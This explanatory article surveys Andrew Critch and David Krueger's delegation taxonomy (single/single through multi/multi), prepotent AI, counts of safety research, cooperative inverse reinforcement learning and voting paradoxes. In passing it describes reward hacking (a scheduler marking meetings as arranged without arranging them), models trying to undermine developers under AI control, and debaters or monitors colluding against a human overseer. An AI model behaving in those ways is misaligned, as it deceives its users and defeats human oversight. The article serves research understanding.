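# Single/single and multi/multi delegation in AI safety research

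## What do single/single and multi/multi delegation mean?

In AI safety research, delegation means that a person or institution hands responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Single/single delegation involves one human and one AI system, and multi/multi delegation involves several of each. The labels come from Andrew Critch, a mathematician who began using them in 2018 while teaching a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. He recalled in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), that he had noticed his students switching between kinds of scenarios without saying which they meant.

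Two years after the course, Andrew Critch and David Krueger used the labels to organize a long report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Critch was then a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Krueger was at Mila, the machine learning institute in Montreal. The report examines how each of twenty-nine directions of technical AI research might help humanity survive, and how it might backfire. Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction from AI at length, and they wanted to give researchers who already took the possibility seriously somewhere to start. They did not try to show that extinction is likely or rank the twenty-nine directions. They did complain that technical safety work had dealt mostly with the single/single case and that this focus can mislead.

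Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as a division of work, which raises the question of who answers for the result. Economists call the party that hands over the task the principal. The principal-agent problem arises when whoever takes on the task has motives that differ from the principal's. Critch and Krueger say "stakeholder" instead of "principal", and their stakeholders are always people or human institutions. Tomašev and colleagues also use "delegation" when an AI system passes work to another AI system or to a person. Such chains fit Critch and Krueger's older scheme if one traces them back to the human at the start. When someone's AI assistant passes parts of a job to five helper programs, one human is still delegating, but it is unsettled whether to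 count one AI system or six.

### The four cases

The label gives the number of humans first and the number of AI systems second. Critch and Krueger's mnemonic for this order is that humans come before AI in history and in importance.

In an example of single/single delegation, a woman lets a scheduling program book her dentist appointment and move her meetings. Things can go wrong between her and the program if she explains badly what she wants or if it does something she did not ask for.

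A haulage firm might run one such program for its drivers' rotas, another for delivery slots and a third for the loading bays. If the firm counts as one principal, this is single/multi delegation. Even if each program does its own job well, the firm can end up with a full delivery schedule on a Friday when half the drivers are off.

In multi/single delegation, several people delegate to one AI system, as when a family shares an assistant. If the father wants Sunday free and the daughter needs a lift to a match, somebody has to decide how the assistant weighs their wishes against each other. Some disagreements will be about facts. Critch and Krueger describe a workshop organiser whose invitees turn down a venue because they wrongly believe it is hard to reach by car. The organiser corrects the mistake and everyone agrees to come, so nobody's wishes have to be traded off.

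Delegation is multi/multi in a city where every household, clinic and firm has its own scheduling programs, all competing for the same appointments and stretches of road. The firm's problem and the family's problem both occur here. There is also a new problem, because each program now interacts mostly with programs that serve other users. The labels describe who has delegated to what, so the same program can move between the four cases without any change to its code.

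### Counting humans and counting systems

The haulage firm counted as one human. Critch and Krueger allow this when an institution is so united and well organised that one could model it as a single person from the AI system's perspective. They treat how to identify such institutions as an open research question. A small firm whose owner settles every dispute qualifies easily. A firm probably does not qualify if its sales director promises customers Friday deliveries while its personnel director promises drivers Friday off, even if only one person signed the software contract. Its programs receive conflicting wishes, which makes the case multi/multi.

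Critch and Krueger point out that even when a committee sends one delegate to instruct an AI system, the system may need a model of the committee, including which members have more authority, to work out what the delegate means.

Pure single/single delegation is an idealisation, because parties other than the user also constrain what an AI system does. Tallinn and Ngo point out in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that the company behind the system wants it to obey the user only within the company's terms and conditions, and that a government wants it to obey only within the law. The idealisation is reasonable as long as these parties set outer limits and don't otherwise interfere.

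Critch and Krueger use "system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, cooperating or not, so the word alone doesn't indicate how many AI systems are involved. They count systems by operational separation. AI programs count as several systems when they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, and when each unit has high-bandwidth connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but only relatively low-bandwidth connections to the other units.

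Engineers today often count systems differently. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), one system may consist of a single agent, meaning one running instance of a language model that does the whole job, or of several agents, such as a planner that breaks up the task, executors that carry out the pieces, and a critic that checks them. If the planner and the executors exchange only short written messages, they are several systems by operational separation, even if the product is called one system.

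Critch and Krueger count units separately because treating the group as one big agent hides the work of dividing responsibilities among the units and balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the whole. They do not rule out the coarser view, and in the Future of Life Institute interview Critch said that he deliberately moves between the two. He compared AI systems to strawberries, which one can count, and AI technology to jam, which spreads. With some mental effort, one can also regard all the self-driving cars in the world as one big system with many stakeholders behind it.

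Suppose a company trains one scheduling model and runs a million copies of it, each for a different customer. The copies have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but they count as a million systems because they operate separately. Each copy works through its own customer's calendar and messages, and little or nothing passes between copies while they run. They can share a data centre, since virtual separation is enough. With a million customers, this is multi/multi delegation. If one logistics company had rented all the copies for itself, it would be single/multi. If the engineers gave the copies a common memory that every one of them constantly read and rewrote, they would be closer to counting as one system. Critch and Krueger offer the definition as a rough one, and it does not quantify "relatively" or set the point at which the copies would become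 one system.

Counting each copy as a separate system, though, overlooks that identical copies tend to behave alike even without exchanging messages. If the model has learned that the passport office is quiet at nine o'clock on Tuesday, many customers may arrive there at that time. Elsewhere in their report, Critch and Krueger suggest that a decision procedure running on many machines at once could consider what would follow if every copy made the same choice, instead of treating its own choice as the only one. They add that copies may differ slightly, so a yes-or-no notion of whether two systems share an identity may prove too crude. The million copies are a million systems for the purpose of tracing messages and responsibilities, but much closer to one system for the purpose of predicting a shared mistake.

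### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger treat three human abilities as integral to successful delegation, however many humans and AI systems are involved. They illustrate these abilities with a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob.

Comprehension is people's ability to understand how an AI system works and predict what it will do. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do before she gives him a job. Current tools for understanding software include debuggers and neural network visualisers. People cannot simply imagine themselves in the machine's place, as Alice can with Bob. Critch and Krueger cite an experiment in which changing one pixel per picture was enough to make an image classifier mislabel about 68% of its test pictures, a kind of failure that nobody would predict from knowing how people see.

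Instruction is the human ability to convey to an AI system what it should do. Alice has to put her wishes in a form that Bob will understand. People might instruct an AI system through typed requests, its code, or recorded data about how people behave. In the interview, Critch described comprehension as information that travels from Bob to Alice, and instruction as information that travels the other way.

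Control is the human ability to keep or regain command of a situation involving an AI system when that communication fails, for example by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Alice can cut off Bob's computer access or fire him, after which his colleagues will normally stop going along with his plans. Pulling a plug could also be seen as an instruction, carried out through the laws of physics, but Critch and Krueger reply that it would be a very special one because its purpose is to override all the others.

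Shutting a program down is rarely enough, because someone then has to take over its task. Critch and Krueger mention an early scheduling assistant, Electric Elves, which researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to arrange meetings, order meals and find presenters. Its designers built it on a mathematical model of when to transfer a decision to someone else, based on the likely quality of each party's decision, how likely that party was to respond at a given time, and the harm a delay would cause.

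All three abilities are harder to define when more people are involved. Critch asks whether a group understands a system when each member does, or only when the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. To share control of their assistant, the family must decide whether any one member may switch it off or all must agree. Critch and Krueger think different systems may need different rules for this.

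### Alignment, and why the authors speak of delegation

Most writers on AI safety would call the single/single problem "alignment". Critch (2020) writes in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that the term usually means getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants (intent alignment), or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). A scheduling program that tries to carry out its user's request but misreads the date is intent aligned but not impact aligned.

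Tallinn and Ngo, who adopt the "try" version from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, stress that a system can only be aligned with a particular principal, and that it may be aligned with different principals in different ways. With one human and one system, the principal is easy to name, but "what the human wants" could still mean her instructions, intentions, ideal preferences or interests, and these can differ.

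Adding people makes it unclear whose wants count when they conflict. Critch's example in the interview is a gamble with a 1% chance of death and a doubled lifespan as the prize, which some people would gladly take and others would refuse. If society as a whole faces such a gamble, no choice is aligned with everyone. Adding systems makes the word "aligned" ambiguous in another way. It could mean that each of the city's scheduling programs does what its own user wants, or that together they produce a timetable the city can accept. Critch and Krueger say that it is unclear which of these the alignment of several systems should mean, and give this as their reason for organising their report around delegation.

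The term "delegation" is easier than "alignment" to apply to large groups because people already delegate in groups. A board of directors delegates to a chief executive and, through her, to a whole staff. Voters delegate to officials, whose staff then both serve and govern those voters. Alignment is still a sub-problem of most delegation problems. Some writers use "alignment" for the much larger aim of making AI technology as a whole fit human values. Critch thinks that aim is important but would prefer a separate name for it, such as "civilizational alignment".

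### Existential safety and prepotent AI

Existential safety means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Safety in the everyday sense is much broader and includes keeping a self-driving car on the road. Critch and Krueger's 2020 report covered only extinction, because people agree more readily on whether humans still exist than on which other outcomes would be as bad. Critch's definition later that year also included risks of comparable moral weight, which brought it closer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage.

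The report calls AI that could pose such a risk "prepotent AI", from an uncommon English word for "very powerful". An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them suddenly agreed that it should end. Critch and Krueger also count a system as prepotent if it becomes so after its release.

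The second condition excludes some transformative technologies. Critch imagines a robot salesman that goes door to door and covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels, disrupting the energy trade and relations between states. This would be transformative, but people could stop it by not answering the door. He thinks humanity could probably give up electricity too, but only with great difficulty. A technology that society depended on even more heavily might become unstoppable for that reason alone.

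Prepotence does not require superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger name capabilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than people can react, or manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Similarly, a virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it. A prepotent system also doesn't have to be a single machine, since Critch and Krueger use "system" to include a collection of separate units with different owners.

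Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions the human species could not survive. Prepotent AI could in principle leave people alive and even well cared for. Critch and Krueger think human survival would be unlikely without much coordinated effort, because humans need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside that range.

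They also call unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI". Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he would have preferred "unsurvivable", because "misaligned" includes a value judgement about where misalignment begins, but some readers of a draft liked "misaligned" better. The report defends the label by arguing that people with very different values, who might never agree on what an aligned system would do for all of them, can largely agree that an uninhabitable Earth would be bad.

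## How much of technical safety research has been single/single?

Critch and Krueger's report comes closest to testing this claim in its comparison with five earlier research agendas. A research agenda sets out the problems that researchers think their field should work on next, so it shows what they intended to do but is only weak evidence of how many papers followed.

### Five agendas, 2014 to 2018

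Soares and Fallenstein wrote the earliest of the five, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version will contain mistakes. These three problems do not include disagreement among the programmers or between the programmers and everyone else.

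*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It describes five problems, all of which can arise with one user and one program. The first is side effects, as when a scheduling program cancels a whole afternoon of meetings to fit in one dentist appointment. The second is reward hacking, as when the program earns its reward by marking meetings as arranged without arranging them. The other three are supervising a system when its work is hard to check, letting it explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

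In the same year, Taylor and colleagues asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* which design principles would keep increasingly autonomous learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. In *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues proposed getting agents to follow "the user's intentions" by learning a reward function from human feedback and then training the agent to score well on it.

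Critch and Krueger find that none of these four agendas directly addresses AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The partial exception is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in which Russell and colleagues ask what research would keep AI robust and beneficial to society as a whole. Critch and Krueger think its section on law and ethics can be read as dealing with delegation by several principals.

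The four-out-of-five figure covers only half of the distinction, because Critch and Krueger recorded whether each agenda dealt with several humans but not whether it dealt with several AI systems. They also picked agendas that shared themes with their own report, which favours people who worried about powerful future AI and leaves out fields such as algorithmic fairness.

Research involving several humans or several AI systems already existed in 2020. Critch and Krueger's report lists twenty-nine research directions, of which twelve are single/single, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi. Critch and Krueger tried to identify existing work that each direction could build on. Their bibliography includes a 2017 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell on a system that serves several masters, and a 2002 paper on the mathematics of decentralised control. The single/single share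 of safety research therefore depends a good deal on which of this work counts as safety research.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

In November 2020, Critch gave ten existing areas of AI research scores out of ten for how much each helps existential safety and how neglected it was or would be. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He was also not neutral, since he said about half his motivation for writing was the worry that alignment research, usually single/single, would not be enough for existential safety.

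Critch sorted each area by the simplest case it applies to. "Zero" means that the basic problem involves no human at all.

| Research area | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
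| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
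| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The three areas that involve several humans average 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.75 for the four single/single areas. Their averages for neglect in 2020 are 5 and 4, a small gap for one person's ratings. The most neglected area, agent foundations, involves no humans. Critch says only that importance and neglect rise "roughly (though imperfectly)" with social complexity.

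Critch's neglect scores measure how far each area fell short of what he wanted, rather than how few papers it had. He gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020 because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, and added that he would have given it a 3 if he were going by the field's size.

The table helps with the boundary problem. Fairness was already popular in 2020, and computational social choice was a fairly mature field, but Critch notes that most researchers in both had not been thinking about existential safety. The evidence for 2020 therefore supports the claim that alignment research usually assumed one human and one system. It would be wrong to say that computer scientists in general had ignored the other cases.

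### Counts of papers since 2022

Four years after Critch and Krueger's report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a count of safety research at AI companies. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper had to be relevant to large-scale risks from accidents or misuse, and either appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there. They sorted the 80 papers that qualified into eleven categories, placing each in the one that fitted best.

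Thirty-one papers (39%) were about improving human feedback, and 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal numbers do. Ten were about robustness and nine were about safety evaluations. None were about multi-agent safety, which Delaney and colleagues define as reducing risks from interactions between AI systems.

They warn that the zero understates what the companies were doing. Google DeepMind had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for cooperation and similar tendencies among several agents, but the search missed those papers, in some cases because the title lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere. The company also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent research, which did not describe its work as safety. The count also leaves out unpublished research.

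A larger gap in the map is that none of its eleven categories covers work on several principals. A paper on how to weigh one group of users against another would have been classified under human feedback or left out, so the map cannot show how much multi/single research the companies did.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, provides a wider and rougher count. Its compilers went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts and sorted about 800 links by research programme, spending about two hours on each entry. They left out policy and misuse, among other things. Excluding the separate lists for each company, the entries contain 772 outputs, of which 62 (8%) are in a section called "Multi-agent first".

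Even the 8% is generous as a measure of multi-agent work, because the section mixes different things:

- Theory and tools for aligning several AI systems account for 24 outputs, or 3% of the total.
- Another 17, about 2%, concern whose values a system should follow, or how to derive its values from something like a social contract.
- The remaining 21 are about aligning AI to roles and practices, or about treating institutions and economies, instead of individual agents, as the thing to align.

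Interpretability, by comparison, has 202 outputs, or 26%.

These numbers could be off by a fair amount. One commenter said that three titles in the review's entry on their own group were made up, probably by a language model, although the links were correct. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had used language models only in ways they listed. Three wrong titles out of 772 would barely change the shares. A bigger problem is that the number of research outputs is a poor measure of effort. According to the review, more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the companies' everyday work of adjusting models by training on the models' outputs, yet the two entries with that name list only 18 research outputs in total. The multi-agent share would probably be even smaller if measured by people instead.

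The 0% and the 8% are not evidence of growth, because the first covers three companies, while the second covers the whole field and uses a much looser category. Shares of "safety research" can also change a lot depending on whether ordinary reliability counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies and six American universities using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, more than fourteen times Delaney and colleagues' total.

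### How Critch's forecasts are doing

Some of Critch's forecasts for 2030 look good so far, though it is too early to score them and none of these counts measures neglect in his sense. He expected interpretability to become much less neglected, and it now makes up about a quarter of the papers in both counts. He expected preference learning to need no extra help, and the related category of human feedback is the largest in the company map.

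He thought agent foundations would stay the most neglected area. In 2020 he estimated that about half the world's progress in it came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Delaney and colleagues report that the institute has since moved away from the subject because it became pessimistic about getting results in time. The 2025 review lists ten outputs under agent foundations.

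Critch forecast zero neglect for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error alongside each other. He did not expect the field to become more "civic-minded" as it grew, unless arguments like his changed people's thinking. The company map is consistent with this, since DeepMind published on interactions between agents while the safety column stayed empty.

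Neither count has a category for fairness, social choice or accountability, so there is little evidence about them. These are the three areas in Critch's table that involve several humans, the part of the field he cared about most, and his forecasts for them are the hardest to check.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Training on human ratings matters most for the numbers, because it is the basis of the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' map. In the usual procedure, raters compare two answers and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a single score. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

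1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose six of ten raters prefer A, the other four prefer B, and all ten are quite sure. The best-fitting gap between their scores for A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Now suppose a single rater can't decide and picks A six times out of ten. The best-fitting gap is the same, so it doesn't distinguish a divided group from a hesitant individual. Training then pushes the system towards A for everybody, including the people who wanted B.

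Many humans took part in this, so one could call it multi/single delegation. Critch classifies preference learning as single/single, and he and Krueger found that Leike and colleagues' agenda, which relies on the same kind of training, does not directly address situations with several stakeholders. The single/single label seems right for the research, which Delaney and colleagues describe as work on getting good feedback when people struggle to judge a system's answers. A single rater would have that difficulty too. The raters may also not be principals, since contractors who apply a company's guidelines are closer to a measuring instrument the company uses.

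The classification is less convincing for the products. A chatbot with millions of users serves many principals, and pooling ratings settles some of their conflicts by something like a majority vote, whether or not anyone at the company chose that rule. Moving all 31 papers on human feedback to multi/single would make the field look preoccupied with groups of people, although a paper could fall into that category without addressing whose ratings should count. Sorting papers by the question they address describes the field better than sorting them by how many people supplied the data.

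The difficulty remains when written principles replace some of the ratings. In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against a fixed list of standards written by humans. Any bargaining between people with different values has to happen before training, when somebody drafts the list, and a technical paper can then treat the list as the wishes of one principal.

Debate raises the opposite problem, with several systems and one human. Two instances of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides. The instances normally count as two systems under operational separation, so debate is single/multi. Delaney and colleagues nevertheless put it under human feedback, since its purpose is to help the judge evaluate answers that would otherwise be too hard to assess.

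The same goes for much of AI control, a family of methods for getting safe work out of a model that may be trying to undermine its developers. In one method, a second model checks the first one's work. The 2025 review lists 22 outputs on control, 6 on debate and 8 on AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems. Adding these 36 to the 24 on aligning several systems raises the share of work with more than one AI system from 3% to about 8%. But the systems in the added work are supposed to serve the same developer or judge, so all 36 outputs count as single/multi and the multi/multi share doesn't change.

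These methods bring a multi-agent question into single-principal research. The safeguard fails if the two debaters, or the monitor and the model it watches, cooperate against the human. Delaney and colleagues mention such collusion as a reason to study interactions between AI systems, even for a developer who only wants to oversee its own model.

Interpretability doesn't fit neatly either. A researcher who traces how a network does arithmetic is studying one system and no principal. Critch calls the area single/single because that is the simplest case in which it is useful, but he rated it so highly partly because it could help institutions that rely heavily on AI remain transparent to each other. The counts are better evidence that safety researchers mostly study one AI system at a time than that they mostly study one human with one system, because much of this work involves no particular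 human.

### What researchers and funders have been asking for

Researchers' priorities have shifted more than the counts have. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. On five-point scales, respondents rated whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area's "promise", with a maximum of 25.

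| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6 to 7 |
| Managing conflicts between different values | 10 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |

Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues present this as the top 30 out of 105, but they had dropped 29 areas that attracted too few ratings, so only 76 were ranked. The choice of raters is a more serious weakness. Invitations went mainly to people who had written notable papers in each area, and respondents chose the categories they knew best. The seven people who rated multi-agent evaluations so highly may well work on them, and nobody can check because the survey was anonymous.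 The survey does show that a handful of specialists think the work is important and would benefit from a modest amount of money.

At least one funder, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, also includes multi-agent risks in the last of its research agenda's three aims, alongside the oversight of systems with superhuman abilities. That aim concerns several AI systems, whereas Critch and Krueger had found that the four earlier agendas did not address several principals.

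*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) still describes its subject as understudied and split between different fields. People who propose a new agenda usually make such claims, but the counts support this one. On the evidence up to 2026, the focus on single systems has weakened since 2020 but persists. Research on several AI systems now has its own agendas and funding, and makes up between 3% and 8% of recent output, depending on whether debate and control are included. Research on several principals is harder to find in the figures. One review includes 17 outputs on it, four people rated the area in one survey, and the map of the three leading companies has no column for it.

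## Why did researchers start with one human and one system?

Few of the researchers who focused on one human and one AI system recorded why. Most of the explanations were given in retrospect, especially by Critch, who was arguing that the field should move beyond that focus. Some of these explanations would also justify the focus, but others, such as what customers will pay for, only explain how it arose.

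### A simple case that is still hard

Critch and Krueger write that the single/single case is tempting to someone new to extinction risk because it seems simpler. If AI wiped out humanity, one could describe almost any version of the disaster as an AI system failing to do what humans wanted. The obvious research question is then how to make a system do what humans want, which in 2020 was still difficult in many domains even with one human. Critch and Krueger suggest that this is perhaps why so much technical safety work was single/single, but they are inferring other people's motives.

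The examples researchers used at the time fit the suggestion. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A second owner or robot would not help explain this failure, so it makes sense to leave them out.

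This reasoning justifies the focus only for failures that can happen with one human and one system. It also treats the wants of many humans as if they were the wants of one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch complained that the usual story has one big agent called "the humans" and another called "AI". He doubted that people and AI systems would really relate to each other that way.

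### A first step towards the other cases

Critch and Krueger also give a reason to start with one human and one system. They call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely introducing highly intelligent AI systems into society, since more complicated arrangements are unlikely to work if nobody can get one system to serve one person. For example, a scheduling program that gets its user's preferences wrong will also negotiate the wrong appointment with her dentist's program.

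The researchers expect findings about single/single delegation to help research on single/multi and multi/single delegation, and findings about those two to help with multi/multi. Their report follows this order. If a direction is useful in several cases, they discuss it under the earliest one, so the twelve directions they list as single/single may include work that matters just as much for larger groups.

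Critch wrote later in 2020 that many people who thought about alignment, himself included, saw it as a stepping stone to the safety of society as a whole. That view justifies working on alignment first, but it doesn't settle when to start on the safety of society. Critch compared alignment researchers with AI researchers in general, who had treated more capable systems as a stepping stone to safe and useful ones and had been slow to start on safety.

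Critch accepts the same kind of order for research on side effects. Researchers can first stop a system from causing problems for its own user, then stop it from harming outsiders, and then deal with harm that arises when several systems interact. Each stage is harder than the one before. He adds that the last stage will become urgent very soon after the second, because by then companies will have products they can legally sell.

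The argument assumes that what researchers learn about one human will also apply to several. Some of it clearly does, such as methods for finding out what is going on inside a model, but some of the mathematics does not.

### A game for one human and one robot

Critch said in the interview that people asked to write down the alignment problem will write one utility function for a human and another for an AI system. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much somebody wants them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the best-known model of this kind in 2016.

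Researchers were improving on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from her behavior, assuming she pursues them in the best way. One flaw is that if she wants coffee, a robot might adopt that goal as its own and try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing her some. Another is that watching her make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn, because she won't stop to show where the spare coffee is or explain what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

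Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning turns this into a game with two players:

1. At the start, chance picks a value θ that describes what the human wants. She sees it and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value is.
2. In every round, both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The world then moves to its next state.

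In one of their examples, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. But the robot would then conclude that she strongly favours paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she hardly cares which she gets and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items to gain 3.2 on the robot's.

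She teaches the robot without being told to, because they have the same reward and she gains nothing by misleading it. When people share a robot, one of them can gain by misleading it, so the robot can no longer assume that a demonstration shows a person's true values. Suppose two colleagues use the robot, which serves the average of their values. One has a θ of 0.6 and the other 0.45, so the average is 0.525 and the robot's best choice is 50 of each, worth 50 to both colleagues. The robot would switch to 90 paperclips if it estimated that the average was above 5/9, or about 0.56. The first colleague can make it switch by acting as if she cared only about paperclips. This raises her own result from 50 to 54 and lowers her colleague's from 50 to 40.5.

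The original game is also unusually easy to solve. When players who share a goal each hold private information, the best joint plan may depend on everything each of them has seen. General methods for finding that plan take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In this game the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that one can therefore rewrite the game as a problem with a single decision-maker. With 100 states of the world and 10 possible values of θ, the new problem has 1,000 hidden states. The robot can act optimally by tracking the current state and its beliefs about θ.

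In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) kept to one human and one robot. Because the human has all the relevant information, they could cut the complexity by an exponential factor, which let them solve larger problems and relax the assumption that the human is rational. Progress like this gives researchers a reason to stay with one human, although that is an inference from the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention humans with competing objectives in a single sentence, as an interesting extension to consider.

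They also write that AI misalignment comes entirely from what the robot doesn't know, since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the robot. With several people, there may be no correct reward function.

### Three people and no best choice

Suppose three sisters share an assistant and ask it to book one of three holidays, A, B or C. Anna ranks them A-B-C, Beth B-C-A and Cara C-A-B. Anna and Cara prefer A to B, Anna and Beth prefer B to C, and Beth and Cara prefer C to A. Whichever holiday the assistant books, two of the sisters would have preferred the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox.

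No set of scores can represent these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If engineers fit the standard reward model to the sisters' votes, the best fit gives all three holidays the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the real vote is always two to one.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each individual has a consistent ranking, so a single principal's preferences can't contain a cycle. They acknowledge that real people are less consistent than that, so having one principal removes the difficulty less completely in practice than in theory.

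Cycles are fairly rare with three options. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible mixtures of the six rankings produced one. The probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of options grows, if there are at least three raters and they draw their rankings at random from one of two standard models. This matters for language models, which can answer the same question in a huge number of ways. However, people don't form opinions at random, and a cycle is sometimes harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so a system could give the fourth. They prove that, under similar assumptions, such winners also become rare as the number of options grows.

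Other voting rules have related problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required the group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, and to rank any two options using only its members' rankings of those two. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem*, these seemingly innocuous conditions require a dictator, a person whose ranking the group always follows. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) shows that this result is closely related to the sisters' problem. If a rule keeps Arrow's other conditions and drops only the requirement that the group's ranking be consistent, the result includes a cycle through every available option.

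Arrow's impossibility theorem is not an obstacle when an assistant serves a single principal. Copying her ranking makes her a dictator in Arrow's sense, but it meets his other conditions, and nobody has grounds to object because there are no other principals to overrule.

The theorem's implications for groups are less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some writers conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion, while others think it unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions. The theorem matters even less for existential safety. It applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but nearly everyone ranks human survival above extinction. When everyone prefers one option to another, Arrow's conditions require the group's ranking to reflect that preference. Although the theorem is a good reason to be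 careful about calling a system "aligned" with a group, it is a poor reason to delay research on how a group could avoid a disaster that none of its members wants.

### One dominant superintelligence

The idea of one human directing one system is older than AI safety research. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of disaster when "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose that they have communicated incompletely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with another line from the same article, about making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire. In 1951, Alan Turing had instead imagined multiple machines, which he expected to sharpen their wits by talking to each other and, at some stage, to take control.

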